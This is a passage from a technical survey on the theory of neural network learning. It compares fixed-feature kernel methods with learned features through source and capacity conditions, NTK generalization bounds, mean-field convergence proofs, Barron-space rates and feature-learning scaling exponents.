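For targets known only to be smooth, learning the hidden weights does not improve the rate. Yang and Zhou's approximations all use hidden weights spread evenly over a sphere and control the mean square of the output weights, so they lie in the RKHS for fixed hidden weights. Liu, Mao and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Neural Network Approximation via Empirical Least Squares with Deterministic Samples*, describe a similar result for finite width. On a sphere, fitting only the output weights of n evenly spread neurons achieves an error of order n^(−r/d). For ReLU neurons, this result covers even functions with up to (d + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives.

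Barron targets are different, and a single ReLU neuron is enough to show it. As shown earlier, a model with fixed features has to replace it by a cluster of similar neurons, whose RKHS norm is of order δ^(−d/2) if they lie within a distance δ. The cluster's average differs from the neuron mainly in a strip of width about δ around the kink, by about δ, so the error is of order δ^(3/2). In terms of the norm κ, the error is

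κ^(−3/d)

and summing the neuron's spherical harmonics shows that no function in the RKHS improves on this by more than a constant factor. At d = 12, a tenfold cut in error takes 10,000 times the RKHS norm, although one learned neuron would be exact.

E and Wojtowytsch prove more generally that for some Barron function the error falls no faster than κ^(−4/(d−7)). At d = 12 this bound would allow the error to fall tenfold when the norm grows only 18-fold, so it understates the gap. One reason is that they let the kernel's eigenvalues, sorted by size, fall like i^(−1/2+3/(2d)). The eigenvalues are the squares of the neuron amplitudes computed by Yang and Zhou, and they fall faster, like i^(−1−3/d). The RKHS is therefore smaller than E and Wojtowytsch assume.

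Counting features instead of measuring norms leads to the same conclusion. Siegel and Xu consider how well n features can approximate all Barron functions of norm 1. With the best possible fixed features, the worst-case error is of order n^(−3/(2d)), whereas learned neurons achieve n^(−1/2−3/(2d)). With d = 12 inputs, cutting this error tenfold takes 40 times as many learned neurons or 100 million times as many fixed features.

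## Guarantees when the features stay fixed

The approximation rates so far leave out the error from having only n noisy samples. In the kernel regime we can calculate the total error, because a very wide network behaves like a kernel method. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a theorem that makes this similarity precise for two-layer ReLU networks with biases. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability its output stays within any chosen distance of the predictor produced by gradient descent in the RKHS, at every input and training time.

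Kernel ridge regression with penalty λ is a convenient stand-in for this process, since stopping gradient descent at time t has about the same effect as setting λ = 1/t. In this section, "error" means excess risk.

### The source and capacity conditions

A kernel and a distribution of inputs together give a list of orthonormal functions eᵢ and eigenvalues μᵢ, sorted from large to small, with

k(x, x′) = Σ μᵢ eᵢ(x) eᵢ(x′)

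On a circle with uniform inputs and a rotation-invariant kernel, the eᵢ are sines and cosines. Write the target as f* = Σ cᵢeᵢ. Its squared RKHS norm is Σ cᵢ²/μᵢ. The source condition with exponent β replaces this sum by a graded version:

Σ cᵢ²/μᵢ^(2β) ≤ B²

for some finite B. At β = 1/2 this is membership in the RKHS with norm at most B, and at β = 0 it only requires f* to be square-integrable. The capacity condition describes the kernel. It has exponent γ, between 0 and 1, if μᵢ falls like i^(−1/γ).

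With unlimited data, ridge regression multiplies each coefficient cᵢ by μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ), which leaves a squared bias of

Σ (λ/(μᵢ + λ))² cᵢ²

The factor λ/(μᵢ + λ) is at most 1 and at most λ/μᵢ, so it is at most (λ/μᵢ)^β for any β between 0 and 1. The squared bias is therefore at most B²λ^(2β).

With n samples, noise adds a variance of order 1/n for each coefficient that the penalty leaves roughly intact. Those are the coefficients with μᵢ > λ, and there are about λ^(−γ) of them. The usual smooth count, Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ), is called the effective dimension. The variance is then of order λ^(−γ)/n. Setting it equal to λ^(2β) gives λ = n^(−1/(2β+γ)) and an error of order

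n^(−2β/(2β+γ))

If the eigenvalues fall like i^(−1/γ) and no faster, no other method has a better rate over all targets that satisfy the source condition. As β increases past 1, the rate for gradient descent keeps improving, but the rate for ridge regression does not.

When γ = 1/2, cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times the data at β = 1/2, 100 times at β = 1/4 and 3,200 times at β = 1/10. The amount of data needed rises steadily as β falls, with no jump at 1/2, so realizability is one point on a continuous scale of β.

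Whether a target is realizable may not affect the rate. Li and colleagues give the example of kernels whose RKHS consists of the functions with q square-integrable derivatives, where q > d/2. If the target has r derivatives, then β = r/(2q) and γ = d/(2q), and the rate is n^(−2r/(2r+d)), which does not depend on q. With three inputs and a target with two derivatives, a kernel with q = 2 makes the target realizable and one with q = 4 does not, but both give n^(−4/7), though the smoother kernel needs a smaller penalty.

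### What changes below one half

The bias calculation works for every β, but the rest of the proof is harder when β is below 1/2. With unlimited data, ridge regression would find a function whose squared norm can reach B²λ^(2β−1), a limit that grows without bound as λ shrinks. Proofs that compare the learner with a fixed member of the RKHS no longer apply.

A further difficulty is that a few unusual inputs may dominate the fit. The influence of an input x at penalty λ is its leverage,

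Σ μᵢeᵢ(x)²/(μᵢ + λ)

The leverage averaged over inputs is the effective dimension, which is of order λ^(−γ), but at the worst input the only general bound is k(x, x)/λ. The standard argument requires n to exceed the largest leverage, up to logarithmic factors, which with this bound means n ≥ 1/λ. With the optimal penalty, 1/λ equals n^(1/(2β+γ)), so the requirement becomes 2β + γ ≥ 1. Every realizable target satisfies this condition, but the last example fails it because β = 1/4 and γ = 3/8 give 2β + γ = 7/8.

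The condition also narrowly excludes functions drawn from a Gaussian process with the same kernel. The i-th squared coefficient of such a function has mean μᵢ, so the expected sum in the source condition is Σ μᵢ^(1−2β), which is finite exactly when 2β + γ < 1.

A tighter bound on the leverage can remove the restriction. Suppose that, for some α between γ and 1, Σ μᵢ^α eᵢ(x)² is bounded by a constant for all inputs x. The leverage is then at most of order λ^(−α), and the requirement weakens to roughly 2β + γ > α. The embedding index is the infimum of all such α. If the eᵢ are uniformly bounded, as sines and cosines are, the index equals γ and the requirement holds for every β > 0. Li and colleagues credit Fischer and Steinwart (2020) with introducing this kind of condition.

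*On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (Wang, 2026) extends the result to a finite number M of random features, which is the finite-width model with fixed hidden weights. Ridge regression on the features reaches the optimal rate whenever 2β + γ exceeds the embedding index, even if the noise has only a few finite moments. Wang's experiments, which use a kernel with γ = 1/4 and targets with β as low as 0.1, support the predicted rates.

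Misspecification does raise the number of features. The table gives the counts for 10,000 samples at γ = 1/2, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Source exponent β | Features drawn without regard to the data | Features drawn in the most favourable way |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 460 | 22 |
| 1/4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1/10 | 520,000 | 720 |

At β = 1/10, ordinary sampling needs more features than there are samples, so solving the exact kernel problem would be cheaper.

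### Gradient descent on deep networks

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for the networks themselves. The result covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth trained by gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent, for any β > 0 with 2β + γ > 1. Earlier theorems with this rate covered only two-layer networks with smooth activations.

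The proof relates the trained network to the target f* through four comparisons: the network with its linear expansion, the expansion with gradient descent on the finite network's random kernel, that kernel with the infinite-width NTK, and gradient descent on the NTK with f*. Only the last comparison involves the source condition. The errors from the other three shrink as the width grows, provided training stops after about n^(1/(2β+γ)) steps. The proof also needs the number of training steps to be somewhat below n, which is why it assumes 2β + γ > 1.

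This restriction is mild for the NTK. When inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, γ is (d − 1)/d and the RKHS contains the functions with d/2 derivatives, so a target with r derivatives has β = r/d. The condition 2β + γ > 1 therefore reduces to r > 1/2. A single ReLU neuron has just under 3/2 derivatives and satisfies this, but a target that jumps from 0 to 1 across a hyperplane has just under 1/2 and narrowly fails.

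The theorem thus covers the single neuron, which no RKHS argument could, but convergence is slow. With d = 12, the neuron has β ≈ 1/8, and cutting the error tenfold takes about 46,000 times as much data, compared with about 80 times as much for a target in the RKHS.

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the widths are polynomial in n, d and the depth, but the widths are still enormous. One condition requires a width of at least n^((6β+12)/(2β+γ)), ignoring the dependence on depth. For a thousand samples and γ = 1, this is 3 × 10²² neurons per layer at β = 1/2 and 10²⁷ at β = 1/4. The theorem shows that deep networks can match kernel methods in principle, but no practical network satisfies its premises.

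Zhou and colleagues also initialize the neurons of the last hidden layer in cancelling pairs, so that the network starts at exactly zero. They note that one can relax this by accounting for the extra error, but that error can be large. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Chen and co-authors for networks with ordinary independent Gaussian weights, where the best rate is n^(−3/(d+3)) however smooth the target f* is. This is because training in the kernel regime has to learn the difference between f* and the initial output f₀. Since f₀ is a draw from the prior, with just under 3/2 derivatives, the difference is outside the RKHS even if f* is inside. With 12 inputs the rate is n^(−1/5), so cutting the error tenfold takes 100,000 times the data.

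### Constants that grow with dimension

All these rates hold for a fixed dimension d, and their constants can depend strongly on d. Li and colleagues review what happens when n and d grow together, for inputs uniform on the sphere and a smooth kernel k(x, x′) that depends only on x·x′. If n is much larger than d^ℓ but much smaller than d^(ℓ+1), ridge regression with a small penalty learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, and essentially nothing else. No other combination of the functions k(·, xᵢ) does better.

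With 100 inputs and 100,000 samples, for example, the learner recovers only the quadratic part of the target. If the target is a multiple of x₁x₂x₃, the learner's error is close to that of always predicting zero. Yet this target belongs to the RKHS in every dimension d, and its squared norm grows like d³ when we scale the target to have variance 1.

### A bound computed from the sample

The source exponent of a real target is unknown. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, avoid it by giving a bound that one can compute from the training data. They train the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network until it fits all n labels. Let H be the matrix of the corresponding infinite-width NTK on the training inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction, the expected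 loss on new data is at most about

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n)

In the proof, the total distance that the weights move during training equals √(yᵀH⁻¹y), the smallest RKHS norm of any function that matches the labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For networks whose weights stay within distance D of their initial values, it is about D/√(2n). The gap between training and test loss is at most twice this complexity, and the training loss is close to zero.

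The width does not appear in the bound, but the proof works only when the width is large. Arora and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of classes from MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the bound rose along with the test error.

The bound does not formally assume realizability, but it is only useful if yᵀH⁻¹y grows more slowly than n. For targets in the RKHS, yᵀH⁻¹y is at most the target's squared RKHS norm. Arora and colleagues verify this for linear functions, even powers of w·x, and sums of these. Odd powers above the first are not included because their network has no biases.

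If β is below 1/2 and the labels have no noise, summing the contributions from the first n eigenfunctions suggests growth of up to n^((1−2β)/γ). The bound then tends to zero only if 2β + γ > 1, the same threshold as before. Label noise adds a larger term, about n^(1/γ), which always grows faster than n because γ is below 1. The earlier example with random steps has γ = 1/2, and random signs there gave about 2n². With a thousand samples, the bound would be about 63, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

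The theorem also requires the smallest eigenvalue of H to stay above a positive constant, and the required width depends on that constant. Zhou and colleagues point out that this eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows, and their proof does not need the assumption. They also stop training early, so their result allows for noise.

### Consistency without realizability

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, study classification with bounded inputs, labels ±1 and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))). The target, which is the probability of each label given x, can be any measurable function. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network, trained by gradient descent on its hidden weights and stopped early, approaches the lowest risk that any function can achieve as width, data and training time grow together. The probabilities that the network assigns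 to the labels also converge to the true ones.

Universal approximation replaces realizability in the proof. The learner's risk is compared with that of an infinitely wide reference network in the kernel regime, which displaces each random neuron v by a vector U(v). Let R be the length of the longest displacement (or 4, if that is larger). Leaving out logarithms and terms that vanish with width, and supposing that we know R and stop accordingly, the excess risk after t steps is at most of order

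[excess risk of the reference network] + R²/t + R√(d³/n)

For any ε > 0, some reference network with finite R makes the bracketed expression less than ε. The number of samples needed is then of order R²d³/ε².

If the problem is realizable, meaning one reference network equals the best predictor, R is fixed and n grows like 1/ε². Otherwise R has to increase as ε falls, and the source condition indicates how fast. Reducing the squared bias to ε requires λ = ε^(1/(2β)), and the squared RKHS norm is then of order ε^(−(1−2β)/(2β)) for the hardest targets. R is at least as large as the RKHS norm, because R is a maximum and the norm is a root mean square. Cutting the error tenfold therefore multiplies the sample bound by 100 at β = 1/2, but by at least 1,000 at β = 1/4 and a million at β = 1/10. For an arbitrary target, no β is guaranteed, so the result is consistency without a rate.

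The required width also grows quickly as ε shrinks. With R treated as a constant, the result of Ji and colleagues requires about 1/ε⁸ neurons if one knows the right stopping distance and 1/ε^(40/3) if not. At ε = 0.1, these are about 10⁸ and 2 × 10¹³ neurons.

Early stopping matters because fitting noisy labels exactly can make predictions much worse. Ji and colleagues prove that if a classifier with a single input variable matches every training label and gives the same answer between neighbouring points with the same label, its error rate on noisy data stays a fixed amount above the optimum, however large the sample. They do not show that trained networks satisfy these conditions. Li and colleagues collect several results in which exact interpolation of noisy labels fails for kernel methods in fixed dimension. Interpolation can succeed when n and d grow together.

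### Exponents measured on images

One can estimate where real targets lie by measuring how fast the test error of a kernel method falls with n. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, did this with two-class versions of MNIST (such as odd against even digits) and CIFAR-10. The error fell like n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10. A Gaussian kernel and the kernel exp(−c|x − x′|) gave nearly the same exponents.

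To convert these numbers into source exponents, we have to know whether noise affects the curve. Without noise, the penalty can be tiny, and n samples determine roughly the first n coefficients, leaving an error of Σ cᵢ² over i > n, which is of order n^(−2β/γ). Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, show that even with noisy labels a learning curve follows this faster rate at first, then slows to n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) once the noiseless error has dropped to about the noise variance.

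A target in the RKHS would have an exponent above 1 without noise and at least 1/2 with noise. The exponents measured for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are both below 1/2, so neither target behaves like a member of the RKHS. Assuming no noise, β is 0.2γ for MNIST and 0.05γ for CIFAR-10. Assuming noise, β is about 0.33γ for MNIST and 0.06γ for CIFAR-10. Since γ is at most 1, β is below 1/2 in every case.

The noiseless interpretation seems more plausible at these sample sizes. If the labels had noise with standard deviation 0.1, an exponent of 0.4 would fall to about 0.29 only after about 100,000 samples, more than MNIST contains. For an exponent of 0.1, the change would come after about 10²⁰ samples. These estimates ignore constants, and the change can come earlier. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) reports a transition between the two rates for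 MNIST and a Gaussian kernel.

The exponents are still far better than the worst case for Lipschitz targets, which is 1/d, or about 0.001 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Spigler and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the data. They use the distances between nearest neighbours to estimate effective dimensions of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. In their theory, an exponent a in dimension d corresponds to a target with about ad/2 derivatives, which is 3 for MNIST and 1.75 for CIFAR-10. The RKHS of exp(−c|x − x′|) requires (d + 1)/2 derivatives, which is 8 for MNIST and 18 for CIFAR-10. On the sphere, the NTK of a deep ReLU network has the same RKHS as this kernel, so these targets are probably misspecified for wide networks in the kernel regime as well.

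No finite set of images can determine whether a target belongs to the RKHS. The exponents describe the learning curve over the range of n in the experiment, and the curve could steepen at larger n.

### Neural bandits

In a contextual bandit problem, a learner chooses in each round among several options, each described by a vector x, and receives a noisy reward with mean h(x). The regret after T rounds is the total expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. NeuralUCB (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) trains a network on past rewards and adds a bonus for options whose NTK features are still unfamiliar. Its regret bound contains the square root of hᵀH⁻¹h, where H is now the NTK matrix of all options in all rounds and the vector h lists their mean rewards. This quantity stays bounded as T grows if and only if the function h belongs to the RKHS.

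Many analyses therefore assume that h lies in the RKHS with norm at most κ. Kassraie and Krause do so in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (2022) and obtain a regret bound of order T^(1−1/(2d)), up to logarithmic factors. Average regret per round then tends to zero, but when the input dimension d is 12, reducing the bound on it tenfold takes 10²⁴ times as many rounds.

If h is outside the class, let ε be the largest gap between h and the closest function of norm κ. A learner who knew that function exactly and always chose the option that maximizes it could still lose up to 2ε in every round, or up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds when ε = 0.05. For kernel bandits, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) prove an upper bound whose extra term is εT times a factor that grows slowly for smooth kernels.

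The regression rates for small β do not remove this term, because they control the average error over a fixed distribution of inputs. A bandit learner instead selects its own inputs and may keep returning to options whose value the approximation overestimates. If the kernel is universal, raising κ over the rounds makes ε smaller, but it also increases the part of the regret that the learner would incur even if the target were realizable.

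## Guarantees when the features are learned

In the mean-field regime, unlike the kernel regime, training can in principle produce the features that the target needs. A guarantee therefore has to cover whether gradient descent moves the neurons to a good arrangement and how long that takes.

### Training as a flow of neurons

Write θ = (a, w, b) for the weights of one neuron, f_t for the network at training time t, and g_t = f_t − f* for its residual. In this section the labels have no noise, and the risk is ½E[g_t²]. When gradient descent takes very small steps, each neuron moves downhill on the potential

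Ψ_t(θ) = E[g_t(x) aσ(w·x + b)]

which is the correlation between the residual and the neuron's output. The neuron's velocity is −∇Ψ_t(θ). Neurons affect each other only through the residual, so a single equation for their distribution ρ describes an infinitely wide network:

∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ∇Ψ_t)

The same equation describes conservation of mass in fluid mechanics. The time t does not depend on the width m, because the step size is multiplied by m to offset the factor 1/m in front of the sum.

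Mei and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on fresh samples follows this equation closely if the steps are small and the width far exceeds the number of weights per neuron. Their bound on the approximation error grows exponentially with training time t, so it is useful mainly when training converges quickly.

The flow can stop at a network that does not minimize the risk. If all neurons start with the same weights, they have the same velocity and stay identical, so the network never computes more than a single neuron could. In general, the flow stops once ∇Ψ_t is zero at every neuron present. At a minimum of the risk, Ψ_t must also be nonnegative everywhere, even at weights that no neuron has, because adding neurons where Ψ_t is negative would lower the risk.

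### The convergence argument

*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) showed that a sufficiently spread-out initialization rules out convergence to a bad network. *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Pham and Nguyen, 2020) gives an easier-to-follow version. This version is simplest to state for two layers, a bounded activation such as tanh, and squared loss, although Pham and Nguyen's theorem requires a loss with bounded slope.

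The argument assumes that training converges, meaning that the weights approach limits and the velocities of the output weights tend to zero uniformly over the neurons. The velocity of an output weight is −E[g_t(x)σ(w·x + b)], so late in training every neuron present is nearly uncorrelated with the residual g_t.

The next assumption is that the neurons have full support at initialization, meaning that every open region of weight space contains some of them. This holds for Gaussian weights. The flow preserves full support at every finite time T. Running the equations backwards from any θ for time T gives a starting point, and some neurons start close to it. These neurons end close to θ, since nearby starting points lead to nearby end points. The correlation between the residual and σ(w·x + b) depends continuously on w and b, so it is nearly zero for all w and b.

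Finally, universality implies that sums of neurons come arbitrarily close to any square-integrable function, including the limit of the residual. If that limit is orthogonal to every neuron, it is orthogonal to itself, so it is zero and the network has learned the target.

The order of the limits matters here because full support can disappear as t goes to infinity, for example when a student network's neurons gather around its teacher's three directions. The proof therefore uses full support only at finite times, when the correlations are below some small bound, and then lets the bound shrink to zero.

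Chizat and Bach assume less about the initialization. All output weights may start at zero, provided the hidden weights cover their whole space. These neurons form a surface that separates positive from negative output weights, and a continuous flow cannot break it. For any hidden weights w and b, the line of neurons with those weights always crosses the surface, so at least one such neuron is always present.

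Trainable output weights are essential to the argument. Mei and colleagues give an example with fixed output weights, in which a network must distinguish two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and different spreads. With an activation that dips before it rises, training reaches a low risk from one initialization and a high risk from another.

The theorem does not specify how many neurons are enough. Chizat and Bach ran an experiment with a teacher of four ReLU neurons. A student with five neurons failed to match it, while students with 10 and 100 succeeded.

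### Realizability hidden in the convergence assumption

The convergence assumption can require the target to be realizable, even though these theorems assume universality and place no explicit condition on the target's norm. If the weights converge and the residual vanishes, the limiting network equals the target. Chizat and Bach assume convergence in a sense that keeps the mean square of the weights finite, so for a ReLU network without a weight penalty, the target must have a finite Barron norm. In Pham and Nguyen's two-layer theorem, the limiting output weights have a finite average size, so the target must lie in the variation space of the activation. For any other target, the weights cannot converge in the required sense, and the theorems do not apply.

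E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, state a version for ReLU networks that avoids this problem. Only the potential Ψ_t has to converge, even if the weights keep growing. The initial neurons must cover every direction in which the output weight is no larger than the length of the hidden weights. Under further technical conditions, the potential then converges if and only if the risk tends to zero, whether or not the target is in Barron space.

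A short calculation shows why convergence of the potential is enough. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron multiplies its output by four, so θ·∇Ψ_t = 2Ψ_t and

d|θ|²/dt = −4Ψ_t(θ)

Suppose the limit of Ψ_t were negative in some direction. Neurons near that direction would grow exponentially, while turning towards directions where the potential is lower still. The average of |θ|² over all neurons, S(t), would then grow exponentially too, but the next part of this section shows that S(t) grows more slowly than t. So the limit is nowhere negative. Reversing the sign of a reverses the sign of Ψ_t, so the limit is zero everywhere. By universality, the correlation of the residual with any fixed function, including f*, also tends to zero. Averaging the equation for |θ|² over the neurons gives

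dS/dt = −4E[g_t f_t] = −4E[g_t²] − 4E[g_t f*]

The last term tends to zero. If the risk stayed above some positive level, S would eventually fall at a steady rate and become negative, which is impossible for an average of squares.

Here universality does replace realizability, but the theorem gives no rate and assumes that the potential converges. Compactness guarantees convergence only along some sequence of times.

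Mei and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training step and a penalty on the squared weights, which lets them prove convergence instead of assuming it. The noise spreads the neurons over the whole weight space, and the modified flow always converges to its single fixed point. For smooth, bounded activations, the penalized risk comes within any chosen distance of its minimum in a time independent of the width. However, their proof suggests that this time can be exponential in the number D of weights per neuron. The theorem also requires a width exponential in the training time, so the required width would then be doubly exponential in D.

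### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, independent initial weights at the mean-field scaling make all neurons in the second hidden layer compute the same function, by the law of large numbers, because each neuron averages infinitely many independent contributions. Pham and Nguyen avoid this by correlating the initial weights so that the functions computed in each hidden layer have full support among the square-integrable functions. They show that this property holds for any finite training time and passes from layer to layer, so the argument for two layers applies to the last one. The result holds for any depth, but the initialization differs from the independent weights that practitioners use.

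*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps independent weights but changes the scaling. It uses the maximal update parametrization (μP), in which the weights between hidden layers start at about 1/√m in size and the output weights at about 1/m. The learning rates are set so that the features in every layer change by an amount that does not shrink with width. The activation must be smooth, like tanh, and no training input may have inner products of the same absolute value with two others.

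Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that the feature vectors of the training inputs remain linearly independent in every layer throughout training. If training stops, the update to the output weights is zero. This update is the sum of each training input's error times its feature vector, so by linear independence every error must be zero, and the network has reached a global minimum of the training loss.

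Linear independence is a finite-sample version of universality. Some combination of the features matches any labels, so the theorem needs no assumption about the target, but its conclusion covers only the training data. Chen and colleagues also define convergence as weights that stop changing after a finite time. Gradient descent usually only approaches a limit, and the features could become dependent at that limit. Their experiment trained networks with three hidden layers and up to 4,096 neurons per layer on ten photographs from CIFAR-10. Only under μP did the features both change substantially and remain diverse as the width grew.

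### Training time for targets outside Barron space

The convergence theorems allow the risk to fall arbitrarily slowly. Wojtowytsch and E prove that for some targets outside Barron space, the risk must fall slowly, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited data.

They first bound the growth of the weights. The average squared speed of the neurons equals the rate at which the risk R falls, so by Cauchy–Schwarz √S grows at a rate of at most √(−dR/dt). Integrating from time s to time t and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives

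√S(t) ≤ √S(s) + √((t − s)(R(s) − R(t)))

With s = 0 this implies S(t) ≤ 2S(0) + 2R(0)t, but S grows more slowly than linearly. The risk R never increases and is never negative, so R(s) − R(t) is arbitrarily small for all t ≥ s once s is large enough, and S(t)/t therefore tends to zero.

The second step uses this to bound the Barron norm. Since |w|₁ is at most √d times the length of w, and a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, |a|(|w|₁ + |b|) is at most (√d + 1)/2 times |θ|² for each neuron. The Barron norm of f_t is therefore at most (√d + 1)/2 times S(t), so it also grows more slowly than t.

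The last step is the static result that for some Lipschitz target, the error of the best function of norm κ falls no faster than κ^(−2/(d−2)). The risk is half the square of the error, and κ is at most of order t, so the risk falls no faster than

t^(−4/(d−2))

The same bound holds for S(t) when gradient descent minimizes the risk on a finite sample of any size. Na and Yang extend the exponent to 4r/(d − 2r) for targets with r continuous derivatives, where r < d/2.

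With d = 12 and r = 1, the exponent is 0.4, and cutting the risk tenfold takes at least about 316 times as long in the worst case. With 100 inputs instead of 12, it takes at least about 3 × 10²⁴ times as long. The bound weakens quickly as the smoothness r increases. At d = 12, the factor is 3.2 for r = 3 and 1.3 for r = 5. Na and Yang also treat activations that grow faster than the ReLU. For the squared ReLU, the exponent rises to 6r/(d − 2r), which reduces the factor of 316 to 46, although the hard target may then depend on the width.

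Training can be slower than these bounds indicate, because S(t) grows at its maximum rate only if the risk keeps falling substantially. Wojtowytsch and E consider a risk that falls steadily like t^(−p), with p below 1. The same inequality for √S then limits S to order t^(1−p), and for r = 1 the exponent p can be at most 4/(d + 2). At d = 12, reducing the risk tenfold therefore requires training for at least about 3,200 times as long.

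The bounds have the same limits as the static result, so they guarantee a high risk only at widely spaced times. Na and Yang leave open whether momentum methods, which gradient flow does not describe, could train faster.

This obstacle disappears when the target lies in Barron space, but neither paper proves that gradient descent learns every such target quickly. Wojtowytsch and E conclude that a convergence proof for these networks must either assume that a minimizer exists or allow slow rates in high dimension.

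### An experiment with two targets

Wojtowytsch and E compared two kinds of function discussed earlier: a difference of two distances, which is a Barron function, and one built from the largest coordinate, which is not. They scaled both to have mean zero and variance about one, then used gradient descent to train networks of 1,500 ReLU neurons on 20,000 samples in several dimensions, including 30 and 250. They estimated the risk on another 100,000 samples.

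For the Barron target, the risk curves in different dimensions were almost indistinguishable, and the risk fell at least as fast as about t^(−1.5). For the other target, the risk fell more slowly in higher dimensions. With the Barron target, the Barron norm changed rapidly until about t = 7 and then stayed nearly constant, while the neurons mainly changed direction. With the other target, the norm kept growing slowly.

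With 4,000 samples instead of 20,000, the results in dimension 30 were similar. But in dimension 250, where the network has 378,000 weights, the training risk for the non-Barron target fell quickly while the risk on new data rose.

These results agree with the theory, but comparing two targets cannot isolate the effect of membership, because the functions also differ in other ways. For example, the largest coordinate depends on only one input at a time. The theorem also does not show that this function is among the hard ones.

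### Scaling exponents inside and outside the RKHS

Barron space is a natural boundary for learned features, but feature learning can also be measured by how much it helps with targets that are hard for the initial kernel. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) does this in a solvable model. The model's inputs are the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width NTK. A matrix combines them into features, and output weights combine the features into a prediction. Stochastic gradient descent on fresh data trains both the matrix and the output weights. If the matrix stays fixed, the model is a kernel method.

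Bordelon and colleagues use a source exponent twice as large as the β in this report. In the notation used here, with unlimited width and large batches, the risk falls like t^(−2β) for fixed features. Learned features leave this exponent unchanged for β above 1/2, where the target is in the RKHS. For β below 1/2, the risk falls like

t^(−4β/(1+2β))

The exponent nearly doubles as β approaches zero. The table shows how much longer training must run to cut the risk tenfold, ignoring constants.

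| Source exponent β | Time factor, fixed features | Time factor, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1/4 | 100 | 32 |
| 1/10 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/20 | 10¹⁰ | 320,000 |

The speed-up comes from the growing norm of the learned function. Let τ be the time that the fixed kernel would need to make the same progress. Outside the RKHS, the norm of the learned function grows like τ^((1−2β)/2), as in the earlier calculation for ridge regression with λ = 1/τ. Output weights and features grow together, and the norm is proportional to the product of their scales, so the square of each scale is proportional to the norm. The kernel is proportional to these squares, and a larger kernel means faster learning:

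dτ/dt ∝ τ^((1−2β)/2), so τ grows like t^(2/(1+2β))

Substituting this into τ^(−2β) gives the improved exponent. If the target is in the RKHS, the norm stays bounded, the kernel grows by at most a constant factor, and the exponent does not change.

Feature learning does not improve the limit set by the number of parameters, so it reduces computation by less than it reduces training time. If computation is the number of parameters times the number of steps, then at β = 1/4 and capacity exponent γ = 1/2, cutting risk tenfold takes about 316 times the computation with learned features and 1,000 times with fixed ones.

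Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on nonlinear networks of depth 4 and width 512, with inputs on a circle. The target was a sum of waves cos(kθ) with amplitudes k^(−q), where θ is now the angle on the circle. For ReLU networks this gives β = (2q − 1)/4, so the target is in the RKHS when q exceeds 3/2. At q = 2, β is 3/4 for the ReLU but 3/8 for the squared ReLU, so the target is in the ReLU network's RKHS but not in the squared ReLU network's. The measured exponents closely followed the formula across the values of q and the activations tested.

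They also trained convolutional networks on enlarged versions of two image datasets, so that training could use new images throughout. On MNIST-1M, a set of digits produced by a generative model, the risk fell at the rate given by the improved exponent. On CIFAR-5M, it did so at first and later fell faster than predicted.

The discrepancy probably arises because the model can only reweight combinations of its initial features, whereas a nonlinear network can also form new ones. The difference can be large. For a single ReLU neuron with 12 inputs on a sphere, β is about 1/8, which gives exponents of 0.25 for fixed features and 0.4 for learned ones. Both are far below the exponent of about 2 in the earlier single-neuron experiment by Wojtowytsch and E, although the inputs there came from a cube.

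## Data and computation needed for a realizable target

Learning a target with a moderate Barron norm κ takes a manageable number of samples in any dimension. However, gradient methods can take exponential time to find the target, and for some targets no fast algorithm exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Samples for a Barron target

The amount of data needed again depends on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Among functions of Barron norm at most κ, the best fit to n random signs is κ times a single neuron, because an average over neurons cannot correlate with the signs better than its best member. Replacing that neuron with the linear function inside it increases the bound by at most a factor of 2. The best linear function with |w|₁ ≤ 1 puts all its weight on one coordinate, which leaves the largest of d averages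 of random signs to bound. E and colleagues recall the resulting bound, 2κ√(2 log(2d)/n), which does not depend on the width and depends on d only through a logarithm.

Suppose a learner minimizes the training loss plus a suitable multiple of the path norm. For noiseless targets with values between 0 and 1, E and colleagues bound its mean squared error, up to logarithms, by the order of

κ²/m + κ√(log(2d)/n)

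The first term is the sampling bound on the approximation error. With κ = 5 and d = 12 inputs, an error of 0.01 takes about 800,000 samples, ignoring constants. With d = 768 and the same κ, the same error takes only about 1.8 million.

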